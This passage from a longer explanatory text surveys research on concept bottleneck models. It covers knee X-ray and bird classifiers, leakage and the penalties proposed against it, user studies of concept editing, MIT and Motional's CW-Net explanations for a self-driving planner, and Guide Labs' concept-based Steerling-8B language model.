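The first term measures the error in the answer. The second, intermediate supervision, adds up the errors in the concepts and multiplies the sum by a weight, λ. Suppose the network grades a knee 2.5 when the true grade is 2, and misses two concepts by 0.2 and 0.4. With squared errors, the answer contributes 0.25 and the concepts contribute 0.20 before weighting. The total is 0.45 if λ is 1 but only 0.252 if λ is 0.01, so correcting the concepts would barely reduce it. If λ is 0, the result is an ordinary network whose units can represent anything.

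Sequential training fits g to the concept labels first, then trains f on g's predictions, including the mistaken ones. Independent training fits g in the same way but trains f on the true concept labels, so f receives predicted concepts only when the finished network runs. Only joint training uses the error in the answer to update g, so it is the only end-to-end method of the three.

### What the bottleneck costs

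The X-ray data cover 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. The network predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of how severe osteoarthritis looks on an X-ray. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3. Their ten concepts describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone in different parts of the knee. They dropped eight others, such as cysts, because at least 95 percent of the training X-rays didn't show them. The network could not learn such rare concepts, and including them made the predicted grades less accurate. Because the network has no unit for cysts, a radiologist who notices one cannot record it there.

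The bird data consist of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. Crowdworkers without expertise in birds supplied the concept labels and often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same label for each concept. In the table, the X-ray error is the root mean square error, in grades.

| Network | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
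|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and a sequential network trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. That task suits the method unusually well because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. On the bird photographs, every bottleneck network did worse than the ordinary one.

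The last row is the fairer comparison, since that network also learned from the concept labels. It predicts the concepts alongside the answer, much as Tesla's network produces its auxiliary outputs, so overriding a concept does not change the answer. On birds, the joint bottleneck is 3.7 percentage points less accurate than that network.

Koh and colleagues also tried to read the concepts from an ordinary network after training. They used linear probes, simple formulas fitted to predict each concept from the numbers in an inner layer. The probes got 9.3 percent of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 percent for the bottleneck models.

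The bottleneck can also make a network less dependent on irrelevant cues. In one experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50 percent. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so during training such a concept appeared against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues stress that a different set of concepts might not help in this way.

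### Why the best predictor may respond worse to correction

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert to measure the effect of corrections. For each test X-ray, they replaced predicted concept values with the radiologists' labels and recalculated the grade. They started with the concept whose correction had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. Correcting two concepts cut the error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3.

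A single radiologist provided most of the concept labels, whereas at least two assigned each grade. The result therefore suggests that one radiologist working with the network might do better than either alone, though Koh and colleagues say showing this would take careful studies with people.

When the simulated expert corrected all ten concepts, the independent network went from the least accurate of the three to the most accurate. Suppose g tends to report a spur of severity 2 as 1.5. Under sequential or joint training, f learns to treat 1.5 as a sign of the higher grade, so if a radiologist enters the correct value of 2, f predicts too high a grade. An independently trained f has not learned to compensate for g's error, so it is less accurate than the others when given 1.5 but more accurate when given 2.

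Joint training can make corrections useless if λ is too small. With λ = 0.01 on the X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly raised the error. Even accurate concepts don't guarantee that corrections will help. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f with a single linear layer, accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why.

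Overrides were more awkward on the bird network. In the sequential and joint versions, f takes raw scores, which a further function can turn into probabilities. A probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite score, so there is no obvious number to enter for "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". They corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to produce a large gain. A joint network whose f took probabilities benefited more from corrections, but without them it misidentified 22.4 percent of birds, compared with 19.9 percent for the version that used raw scores.

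### How a correct override can spoil a correct answer

Leakage causes a worse problem than compensation for tendencies in g's predictions. Suppose the network has to separate moderate from severe arthritis, and every knee in both groups has a bone spur. The true concept value is always 1, so it can't distinguish the two grades. Joint training may still lead g to output 0.9 for severe knees and 0.8 for moderate ones, with f using 0.85 as the threshold. Anyone reading the concept layer would correctly take both values to mean that a spur is present. The squared concept errors are 0.01 and 0.04, so with λ = 0.01 they add only 0.0001 and 0.0004 to the loss, which is tiny compared with the benefit of telling the grades apart.

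Suppose a radiologist examines a moderate knee, agrees that it has a spur, and sets the value to 1.0. This is above 0.85, so the output changes from "moderate", which was correct, to "severe". The radiologist and the network were both right about the spur, but the override erased the difference in values that f used to tell moderate knees from severe ones.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the X-ray networks leak. They trained bottlenecks with only one concept each. Without leakage, such a network should do about as badly as a predictor that receives only the true label for that concept. Across the ten concepts, that predictor's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, while the joint networks' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, even with λ = 1, the value Koh and colleagues had used. The gap was largest for the tenth concept,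 where the true label gave an error of 0.80 and the joint network 0.44. A joint network with a single unit meant for one concept could thus grade X-rays about as well as an ordinary network. Independent networks had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those of the true-label predictor.

With the true labels for all ten concepts, the error fell to 0.16. An independent network uses the same f, so its error would also be 0.16 if an expert corrected every concept perfectly. Its error without corrections was 0.44, so most of its mistakes came from predicting the concepts incorrectly from the X-ray, not from using known concepts to predict the grade.

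Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. But even independent training doesn't ensure that the model predicts a concept from the right part of the image. When they mapped which pixels the "wing pattern" concept depended on, the maps highlighted the whole bird under both joint and independent training. They caution that mapping methods may not suit these networks. Another possible cause is that all birds of a species share the same labels, so a bird's head can be as good a guide to its labelled wing pattern as its wing.

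In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the loss function, which rewards each unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. In the worst case, one unit could encode the entire image. They simulated corrections on three sets of photographs and found that correcting several concepts could raise a standard bottleneck's error, as the spur example would lead us to expect, because each override can erase some of the hidden signal. On the set where all the networks leaked little, the designs they compared responded almost identically to corrections.

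### Penalties for leakage

Almudévar and colleagues add a third term to the loss. For a yes-or-no concept, this term pulls the unit's score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when absent. The knees that scored 0.9 and 0.8 would then move towards the same number. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small remaining differences less useful to f. A person who overrides the concept can now enter 3 or −3 instead of an arbitrary percentile.

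In one artificial task, the network had to identify an object's shape from concepts that only weakly predict shape. The standard bottleneck was 99.9 percent accurate, but accuracy fell to 24.9 percent under the strongest penalty. Nearly all of the original performance had therefore depended on leaked information, which is a reason to doubt that the concepts explain the network's predictions.

The penalty had less effect on the bird photographs. Almudévar and colleagues left some bird attributes out of the concept set, then measured how much the concept layer revealed about them beyond what the true concepts explained. The layer removed 3.8 percent of the uncertainty about these attributes in the standard network and 2.4 percent under the strongest penalty. Accuracy fell from 77.6 to 73.5 percent under the strongest penalty but rose slightly, to 78.3 percent, under the weakest. Across the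 photograph sets where corrections mattered, networks with weak and medium penalties responded best when the simulated expert corrected only some of the concepts.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, instead penalise an estimate of how much information the concepts carry about the whole image. They report better accuracy and less leakage. On birds, one version of the penalty raised a joint network's accuracy from 70.8 to 72.7 percent and cut a standard leakage score from 4.7 to 2.0. Accuracy rose steadily as simulated corrections accumulated, whereas without the penalty it dipped partway through. On a set of animal photographs, the penalty made little difference, and several networks became slightly less accurate.

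It is less clear that the penalty works for the reason given. Galliamov and colleagues measured the information in standard concept bottlenecks and found that the unpenalised networks had compressed the image more than the penalised ones. They suggest that the unpenalised networks had discarded useful information along with the useless. Networks trained with the penalty were also still less accurate than an ordinary network, which identified 91.9 percent of the birds.

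A simpler remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before f uses it, so that 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1. In tests by Galliamov and colleagues, rounding lowered a joint network's accuracy on birds by almost six points, and the network's leakage score was still 4.3. Rounding removes any signal carried in the decimals, but joint training can still flip a concept to the wrong value when that improves the answer.

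### Testing with wrong corrections

If a network's output depends on its concepts, wrong corrections should make that output worse. Huang, Lai and Yue (2025, revised 2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, give an example of what can happen when it doesn't. They hid the parts of a hummingbird that several concepts referred to. The scores for some of those concepts rose, and two of the four concepts they display became wrong, but the network still named the species correctly.

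Huang and colleagues add a loss that sorts the network's image filters into groups that respond together, so that the evidence for a concept is less scattered. They tested the network on birds, animals and faces by replacing predicted concepts with true values and then with false ones. They compared it with a standard bottleneck and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, leaving more room for other information.

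False values hurt the new network more than the embedding model, which suggests that the new network's answers depended more on the concepts. True values helped it nearly as much as they helped the standard bottleneck. These results are evidence of an advantage over the embedding model, but not over the standard bottleneck. Each curve comes from a single training run, and Huang and colleagues describe the link between their grouping and these responses as an association.

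A network that passes this test responds strongly to its concepts, so it will also follow a mistaken doctor. The simulated experts in most of these studies never made mistakes.

Their experiments also show that a standard bottleneck depends heavily on concept labels. With only a tenth of the labels for the bird photographs, its accuracy fell from 65.3 to 10.4 percent, while the accuracy of the network with grouped filters fell from 68.7 to 63.5 percent.

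### Making a trained network editable

Hospitals and companies may already have a network that works well but has no concept layer. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make such a network respond to concept corrections. The method needs concept labels for only a small validation set, not for the original training data.

The first step is to train a probe, q, that reads the concepts from an inner layer. When a user then enters concept values c′, a program searches for a new set of inner numbers, z′, that matches those values but stays close to the original numbers, z. It does so by minimising

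w L_C(q(z′), c′) + ‖z′ − z‖,

where L_C measures the mismatch between the probe's reading and the user's values, and w sets how much that mismatch matters compared with staying close to z. Finally, the rest of the network calculates a new answer from z′.

The toy driving network that stores distance and speed as their sum and difference shows why this can work. At 30 metres and 20 metres per second, its inner numbers are (50, 10), and a probe can read the distance as half their sum. If a user corrects the distance to 10 metres, the two numbers must add up to 20. The nearest pair that does is (30, −10), which is the right correction because it leaves the speed, half the difference between the numbers, at 20. The speed doesn't change because the directions for distance and speed are at right angles in this code. In a code where they are not, the smallest change that corrects the distance could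 also alter the speed.

Laguna and colleagues found that such edits improved the answers of several ordinary networks but not those of networks trained on chest X-rays. They suggest that the chest X-ray networks may not have relied strongly on the chosen concepts. To address this, they use a program that edits the inner numbers for labelled images to match the true concept values, then fine-tunes the later layers to produce the right answer from the edited numbers. The earlier layers do not change, so the probe remains valid.

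In the X-ray experiment by Laguna and colleagues, networks had to decide whether an image showed any abnormal finding, and the concepts were 13 specific attributes from radiologists' reports. After fine-tuning, corrections improved the network's answers more than they improved those of a concept bottleneck. Even before any corrections, fine-tuning raised the network's chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one from 0.789 to 0.808, compared with 0.765 for the bottleneck. In a simulation with artificial data, corrections still helped after Laguna and colleagues cut the labelled set to 0.5 percent of its original size.

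A doctor could override the diagnosis instead, but Laguna and colleagues argue that she may be able to correct a finding without knowing what diagnosis follows from it, because the relationship between the two is often complex. Their chest X-ray task is a poor test of that argument. The model predicts whether there are any findings, so someone who enters the true findings has nearly given the answer. The method also explains the model's answers less well than a bottleneck does. Fine-tuning teaches the later layers to respond to edits, but without edits the answer may still depend on information that the probe doesn't capture.

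### What real users do

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues ran two online studies that tested concept bottlenecks with people instead of simulated experts. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided whether a bird in a photograph was a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow.

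Each participant classified ten items under one of four conditions. The first group had no help, the second saw only the network's answer, and the third also saw which of six concepts the network had detected. The fourth group could switch each concept on or off and see whether the answer changed. The email concepts included time pressure and a request for a reply, and the bird concepts included a striped chest and a white throat. Bogani and colleagues trained the two stages independently, which is the method least prone to leakage.

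The network's answer was right for eight of each participant's ten items. Participants received no feedback, and the five most accurate in each condition earned a £5 bonus. The table shows the share of items that participants classified correctly.

| Help from the network | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

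With emails, people given any of the three kinds of help did better than people without help, and the three kinds did not differ significantly. Concepts did help when the network was wrong. People who could see but not edit them were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the answer. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, and neither did significantly better than the answer-only group. The best groups averaged 83 percent, compared with the 80 percent a person would have scored by accepting every answer.

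About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow study, the rest scored 86 percent, just significantly better than the answer-only group (p = 0.049). This comparison is weaker than the others because it excludes people based on what they chose to do, and those who remained may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues point out that the same exclusion made no difference with emails. This is some evidence that motivation isn't the whole explanation, though effort may help more when the features are easy to see.

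Those who did edit changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones, but they missed most of the errors. With sparrows, participants changed 33 percent of the wrongly detected concepts and 5 percent of the correct ones. With emails, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. If a network got ten of every hundred concept values wrong, users editing at the sparrow rates would fix about three and spoil four or five correct ones, leaving slightly more errors than before. Some of the participants' edits were probably experiments, since the instructions invited people to explore how the answer changed. A simulated expert, by contrast, supplies the true value every time and often starts with the most useful concept.

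Even so, participants classified 88 percent of sparrows correctly when they edited at least one concept and 79 percent when they edited none. Editing made no significant difference to their accuracy on emails. These figures measure the person's final decision, while the simulations measure the network's revised answer. The benefit could therefore come partly from participants looking more closely at the bird, regardless of how their corrections change the network's answer.

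Bogani and colleagues think that concept bottlenecks are most useful when people find the task hard, can recognise the concepts easily and are willing to edit them. The concepts in the email study were less clear than those in the sparrow study. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts themselves and agreed on 90 percent of the labels for the sparrows and 74 percent for the emails. But the studies also differed in subject and familiarity, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these conditions.

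Being able to edit concepts made people more confident than they were with no help in the sparrow study, but not in the email study. Overall trust in the network didn't differ significantly between the groups that had help. In both studies, however, people who edited concepts gave the system lower ratings than the answer-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice. Editing may have made the network's mistakes more visible, which is useful if it stops people from relying on the network too much.

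The participants were members of the public who chose between two answers and had six concepts to check. A radiologist would know far more, and the bird network of Koh and colleagues has 112 concepts. Bogani and colleagues describe an earlier study that let people with expertise in dermatology edit concepts in a realistic task. That study had no group that worked without the network and no group that saw only the network's answer, so it could not separate the benefit of the concepts from the benefit of having a network.

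## A concept layer added to a working self-driving car

Someone supervising a self-driving car may have only seconds to decide whether to take over, so she needs to predict what the car will do next. To help with such predictions, researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. It adds a concept bottleneck to a planner that already works and shows the driver the concepts on a screen. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described the system as a preprint, and *Nature* published a later version on 2 September 2026.

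The car's driving system is modular. A perception module detects road users and passes them to the planner as a set of objects, along with the map and the route. The planner chooses a trajectory, and a controller follows it. CW-Net makes the planner's choice easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how the perception module detected those objects.

### Two new layers at the end of the planner

The original planner has four learned parts. A scene encoder, H, turns the scene into a list of numbers, h. A trajectory generator, G, proposes candidate trajectories τ₁ to τ_k. A second encoder, E, combines h with each candidate to produce an embedding, and a final reward layer, R, turns that embedding into a single score:

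rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ)).

The car follows the candidate trajectory with the highest score. Kenny and colleagues trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a scoring rule from examples of good behaviour. A high score means the trajectory resembles what a human driver would do.

CW-Net replaces R with two layers. A concept classifier, C, turns each embedding into scores for named situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new reward layer, R′, receives only those scores:

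r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ))).

The researchers trained C and R′ together, with one loss for each. The first loss trains the concept scores to match labels for the type of situation. The second trains the new rewards to give a high probability to the candidate trajectory that the old planner chose. If they give it a probability of 60 percent, the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. At 90 percent, the loss falls to 0.11.

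The weights in the rest of the planner stayed frozen, so a company can add CW-Net to a planner without retraining it from scratch. However, C can only find concepts in the information E already keeps. Unlike the method of Laguna and colleagues, CW-Net requires the choice between trajectories to pass through the concept scores.

### Good driving scores, poor concept scores

Kenny and colleagues tested the planner in closed-loop simulations on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, though it did slightly worse when starting from a stop. Adding CW-Net changed every driving measure by less than 1 percent. Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer and co-author, gives the same figure for the *Nature* version in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026).

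The concepts were much less reliable. In the preprint, their mean accuracy on new data was 54 percent. On average, the classifier flagged 77 percent of the situations that were present (its recall), but only 23 percent of its flags were correct (its precision).

MIT News' account of the *Nature* version, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, reports that CW-Net learned from 130 million labelled examples, which lets it "identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings". But The Rundown's account, *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, reports that the supplementary results still show classification errors.

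The reward layer matched the old planner's driving surprisingly closely, given that its only inputs were such unreliable concepts. One possible explanation is leakage. The researchers trained C and R′ jointly, as Koh and colleagues did with the knee X-ray networks that leaked, and rewarded them for reproducing the old planner's choices. The concept units may therefore carry information about the trajectories that has little to do with their names. Less worryingly, the scores may rise and fall in roughly the right places but cross the threshold for a flag too often. The single-concept test that Margeloiu and colleagues ran on the X-ray networks could help distinguish these explanations.

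### Three stops on a closed course

Kenny and colleagues then installed CW-Net in a real Motional car and tested it on a closed course or private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, with a support engineer and a researcher also in the car. A screen showed the detected objects on a map, the planned trajectory and each concept as a percentage. Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", so its failures are not evidence about Motional's current software.

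In the first event, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. The driver steered the car further from them by hand and switched self-driving back on. The value fell and the car began to move. The researchers could also accurately predict when the car stopped and started here, using the relationship between this value and the car's speed across all their tests.

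This event is weaker evidence for CW-Net than it looks. Moving the car also changed its position relative to the zone, so the test does not completely rule out the driver's first idea. The car was running a variant of CW-Net that computes the concepts alongside the decision rather than as an input to it, so the value on the screen was a useful predictor of the stop but could not have caused it.

The second event had a better follow-up test. The car reliably braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But shortly before each stop, the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. They aligned the recordings of the two runs in time and measured a distance of 1.12 between the concept values and 1.6 between the speeds, compared with an average of more than 200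 for random events. Across the tests, the car tended to slow down when this concept rose above 50 percent.

Removing the cone showed that the driver was wrong, but it did not alone show that the phantom vehicle caused the braking. Something else at that spot could have both raised the concept value and made the car brake. The network's design is stronger evidence, because the concept scores feed into the choice of trajectory.

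In the third event, the driver approached a cyclist at a speed that felt safe and then switched on self-driving. The car stopped every time, apparently in response to the cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent. As the driver became aware of this, they began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

A later analysis showed that the driver was right to be cautious. The perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit the rider. The car stopped only because its built-in rule-based systems overrode the planner, so someone who judged the planner by watching the car would have trusted it more with every test.

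### Faithful explanations and accurate ones

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful, but a faithful explanation can still be wrong about what is on the road. When the car made its stops beside the traffic cone, the explanation "Approaching stopped vehicle" was false as a description, but it was faithful if it was what led the planner to stop. Such an explanation helps an engineer know which mistake to look for, but it would mislead a passenger who took it as a description of the road.

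In the cyclist event, the low value correctly indicated that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account, even though there was a cyclist on the road, but it didn't show why. Kenny and colleagues traced the problem to missing inputs, but they also suggest that the training data may have contained too few cyclists, or that their loss function handled rare cases badly. A planner that avoids cyclists well but represents them under a different concept could also produce a low value, and the driver would then be cautious for no reason.

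The claim of faithfulness covers only part of what the car does. The concepts help determine which candidate the planner chooses, but they don't explain why the trajectory generator proposed those candidates. Kenny and colleagues left out a fourth track event because its cause was in the generator. The concepts also don't explain a stop by the rule-based systems, as the cyclist tests showed, and CW-Net gives no reason for matching a scene to a concept. An earlier design from the same line of research, the prototype-wrapper network, compared each situation with example scenarios, and Kenny and colleagues suggest combining it with CW-Net.

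The screen can mislead even about the part it covers, because it shows the concepts only for the winning candidate and not for the others the planner compared. Suppose the planner is choosing between stopping and driving on, and the reward is the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" minus the score for "close to another vehicle".

| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
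|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Drive on | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The car stops because driving on has a higher score for "close to another vehicle". The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" is the same for both candidates, so it has no effect on the choice. But the chosen candidate's scores convert to 88 percent for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 62 percent for "close to another vehicle", so a driver who saw them would naturally conclude, wrongly, that the car stopped for a stopped vehicle.

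The example also shows why the concept units must encode more than their labels describe. Whether a stopped vehicle is ahead is a fact about the scene, so it is the same for every candidate trajectory. If the scores contained only such facts, all the candidates would get the same reward and the planner could not choose between them. The scores must therefore also depend on the trajectory. Some of that dependence fits the concepts' names, since one path can take the car closer to a vehicle than another. But labels for the type of scene do not determine how the scores should differ between two candidates in the same scene, so training can use those differences to reproduce the old planner's choices.

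Percentages can hide such differences, since scores of −7 and −5 both appear as less than 1 percent. But in the preprint's equations, the reward layer receives the scores themselves, and a difference of two could easily decide which candidate is chosen.

### Why a driver could not simply correct a concept

The driver in these tests could read concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" but did not override them, whereas a person can correct a bird's wing colour. People intervened by moving the car, removing the cone or switching on self-driving at a lower speed, and the driver could also take over.

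That would not work in the two-candidate example. Suppose the driver sees that the road is clear and sets "approaching stopped vehicle" to 0 for both candidates. The rewards drop from 1.5 and 1 to −0.5 and −1, and the car still stops. It also stops if the driver sets the score to 10 for both, which raises the rewards to 9.5 and 9. When the reward layer adds up weighted scores, giving every candidate the same score for a concept adds the same amount to every reward. The concept then has no effect on the decision, whether the driver marks it present or absent.

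The driver could steer the car through its concepts only by entering a different value for each candidate path, which is unrealistic in a moving car. A more complex reward layer could respond to a single value for the whole scene. But overriding "close to cyclist" would not have given Motional's planner the cyclist's position, which it needed to distinguish a safe path from a dangerous one.

Overrides could be more useful to engineers working with recorded drives. For the stops beside the cone, the engineers could give "approaching stopped vehicle" the same score for every candidate and recalculate the choice. If the planner then chose to drive on, the concept must have been decisive in the original stop. If it still chose to stop, the on-screen explanation would be incomplete at best. This would test the explanation more directly than removing the cone did.

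### Whether the display improves people's expectations

Kenny and colleagues ran an online study with 120 people to test whether others would respond to the concepts as the safety driver had. Participants followed a simulation of the main moments from the three track events. One group received CW-Net's explanations, and a control group received generic explanations meant to require about as much mental effort. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief.

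Agreement averaged 3.37 in the group that received the concepts and 5.46 in the control group. This difference of 1.58 standard deviations is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Ratings also varied more among people who received the concepts (standard deviation 1.63, compared with 0.89), so the explanations persuaded some people much more than others.

The result shows that people will give up a mistaken belief when the concepts suggest a different cause. But the driver was mistaken in all three events, so the study can't show whether people would resist a misleading concept. If the cone had caused the stop while "approaching stopped vehicle" was also high, participants might have given up a correct belief after seeing the same explanation. With a precision of 23 percent, false flags would be common. Explanations can also make errors seem more acceptable. In an earlier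 study of image classifiers and similar systems, Kenny and three co-authors found that showing people similar examples made them see the system's mistakes as "less incorrect".

The *Nature* version reports studies that come closer to testing whether people can predict what the car will do. According to The Rundown, one involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another, with 99 participants, compared the concepts with information about the car's speed and steering. The concepts improved people's predictions, including in surprising situations. Speed and steering are themselves clues to the car's next move, so this is a harder test than a comparison with a generic explanation.

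The larger study used recordings made on public roads in Las Vegas while a person drove the car. The scenes are therefore realistic, but they do not show how CW-Net performs when it controls a car in traffic. None of the studies establishes that the concepts reduce crashes.

According to The Rundown, the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of scenarios with one type of planner. They also say there that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them. Unlike online participants, drivers must take their eyes off the road to read a percentage. In the cyclist tests, the driver became aware of the low value only over time, and a backup system was ready to brake on every approach.

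## A language model that predicts through named concepts: Steerling-8B

CW-Net's planner chooses between a few trajectories, but a language model has to choose the next word of a text on any subject, and no list of concepts could name everything that affects that choice. The company Guide Labs therefore built a language model with more than 33,000 labelled concepts and used unlabelled units to represent the rest. *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) announced the model in February, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) described it in full in August. Unlike the designers of CW-Net, Guide Labs trained the whole 8-billion-parameter network with the concepts in place from the start.

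### How a concept contributes to a word

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blank tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and fills them in one at a time, beginning where its prediction is most confident. For each position, a transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a table of output weights to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

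h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, comes from the 33,732 labelled concepts. Each concept i has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1, which depends on the text, and an embedding Kᵢ, a list of 4,096 numbers that is the same for every text. k̂ is the sum of these embeddings, each multiplied by its activation. The second part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 unlabelled units. The residual, ε, is whatever the first two parts leave out.

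The output step only multiplies and adds, so the logit for a token y splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the list of output weights for y. Concept i alone contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y). Suppose a concept for heart emergencies has an activation of 0.5, and its embedding multiplied by the weights for "ambulance" gives 4. The concept then adds 2 to the logit for "ambulance". Raising the activation to 1 would add another 2, which multiplies the odds of "ambulance" against an unaffected word by about 7.

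Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to h, and the module doesn't change the finished model's output until someone edits it. The module is therefore not a bottleneck in the sense used for the knee X-rays. An edit works only if the program keeps the residual ε at its old value, because recalculating it after the edit would cancel the change.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter design that passes only k̂ + û to the output. Madsen and colleagues later tried this with about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a short passage should continue, accuracy levelled off at around 31 percent without the residual and 36 percent with it, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They kept the residual, which leaves a side channel in the model.

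### Labels written by machines

Koh and colleagues could ask radiologists and crowdworkers for concept labels, but Steerling-8B needed labels for more than a trillion tokens of text, so Guide Labs built an automatic system called Atlas. An existing language model tagged 44 million short passages with their subject, purpose and tone, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Atlas sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped the incoherent ones, used a language model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller network then learned to assign the resulting concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages. Nearly all the concepts are subjects, while about 80 describe tone and 8 concern alignment.

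People checked a small sample of 100 concepts. For each one, they saw the words most typical of passages with that label and rated whether the words formed a recognisable idea. The words did so in 55 percent of responses and looked like noise in 17 percent. For 34 of the concepts, raters then scored possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing where the names came from. The machine's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less. These scores are good evidence that the names suit the text, but they don't show whether the unit inside the network does what its name suggests.

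### Four losses

Madsen and colleagues train the transformer and the concept module together with this loss:

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep.

L_LM measures how well the model predicts the hidden tokens. L_concept is the intermediate supervision. The labels indicate only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the loss combines the activations at the individual tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The model can satisfy the label by detecting the concept at any one token.

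L_rec trains the unlabelled units to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the true labelled concepts. L_indep penalises correlation between k̂ and û, which discourages the unlabelled units from duplicating the labelled ones. Guide Labs gave all four losses equal weight.

To limit leakage, the training program replaced the predicted labelled concepts with the true ones about half the time during most of the main training run. This is a partial version of the independent training that kept the knee networks from leaking. In a smaller experiment, Guide Labs phased out the replacement early, and a language model then judged how well each concept's most favoured tokens matched its name. The score levelled off near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when the replacement continued. Without the replacement, the language-modelling loss evidently makes the concepts match their names less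 well. Guide Labs phased the replacement out completely in a later stage of the main run, because a model in use has no true labels, and the score remained at 3.77.

### Turning a concept up or down

The formula for the logit suggests an obvious way to steer the model, which is to override kᵢ. Ismail and colleagues proposed exactly this in 2025. The method that Madsen and colleagues tested acts earlier. It scales the concept's embedding to unit length, e, and adds it to the transformer's inner numbers at every blank position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

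h ← h + γe.

The strength γ differs between concepts so that each concept adds the same amount to the logit of its most favoured token. If one unit of e raises that logit by 2 and the target increase is 10, then γ is 5.

To suppress a concept, the program subtracts the concept's embedding in the same layers and lowers the logits of the tokens that the concept favours. It does not change the logits of the tokens that the concept disfavours. Without that exception, removing a concept for academic publishing made the model favour unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

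After the main training run, steering the model through its concepts worked poorly. Guide Labs steered 72 random concepts and had a language model score each continuation from 0 to 2, once for how clearly it expressed the concept and once for quality. Steering scored 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, a better balance. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength, and Guide Labs concluded that training had not included such edits.

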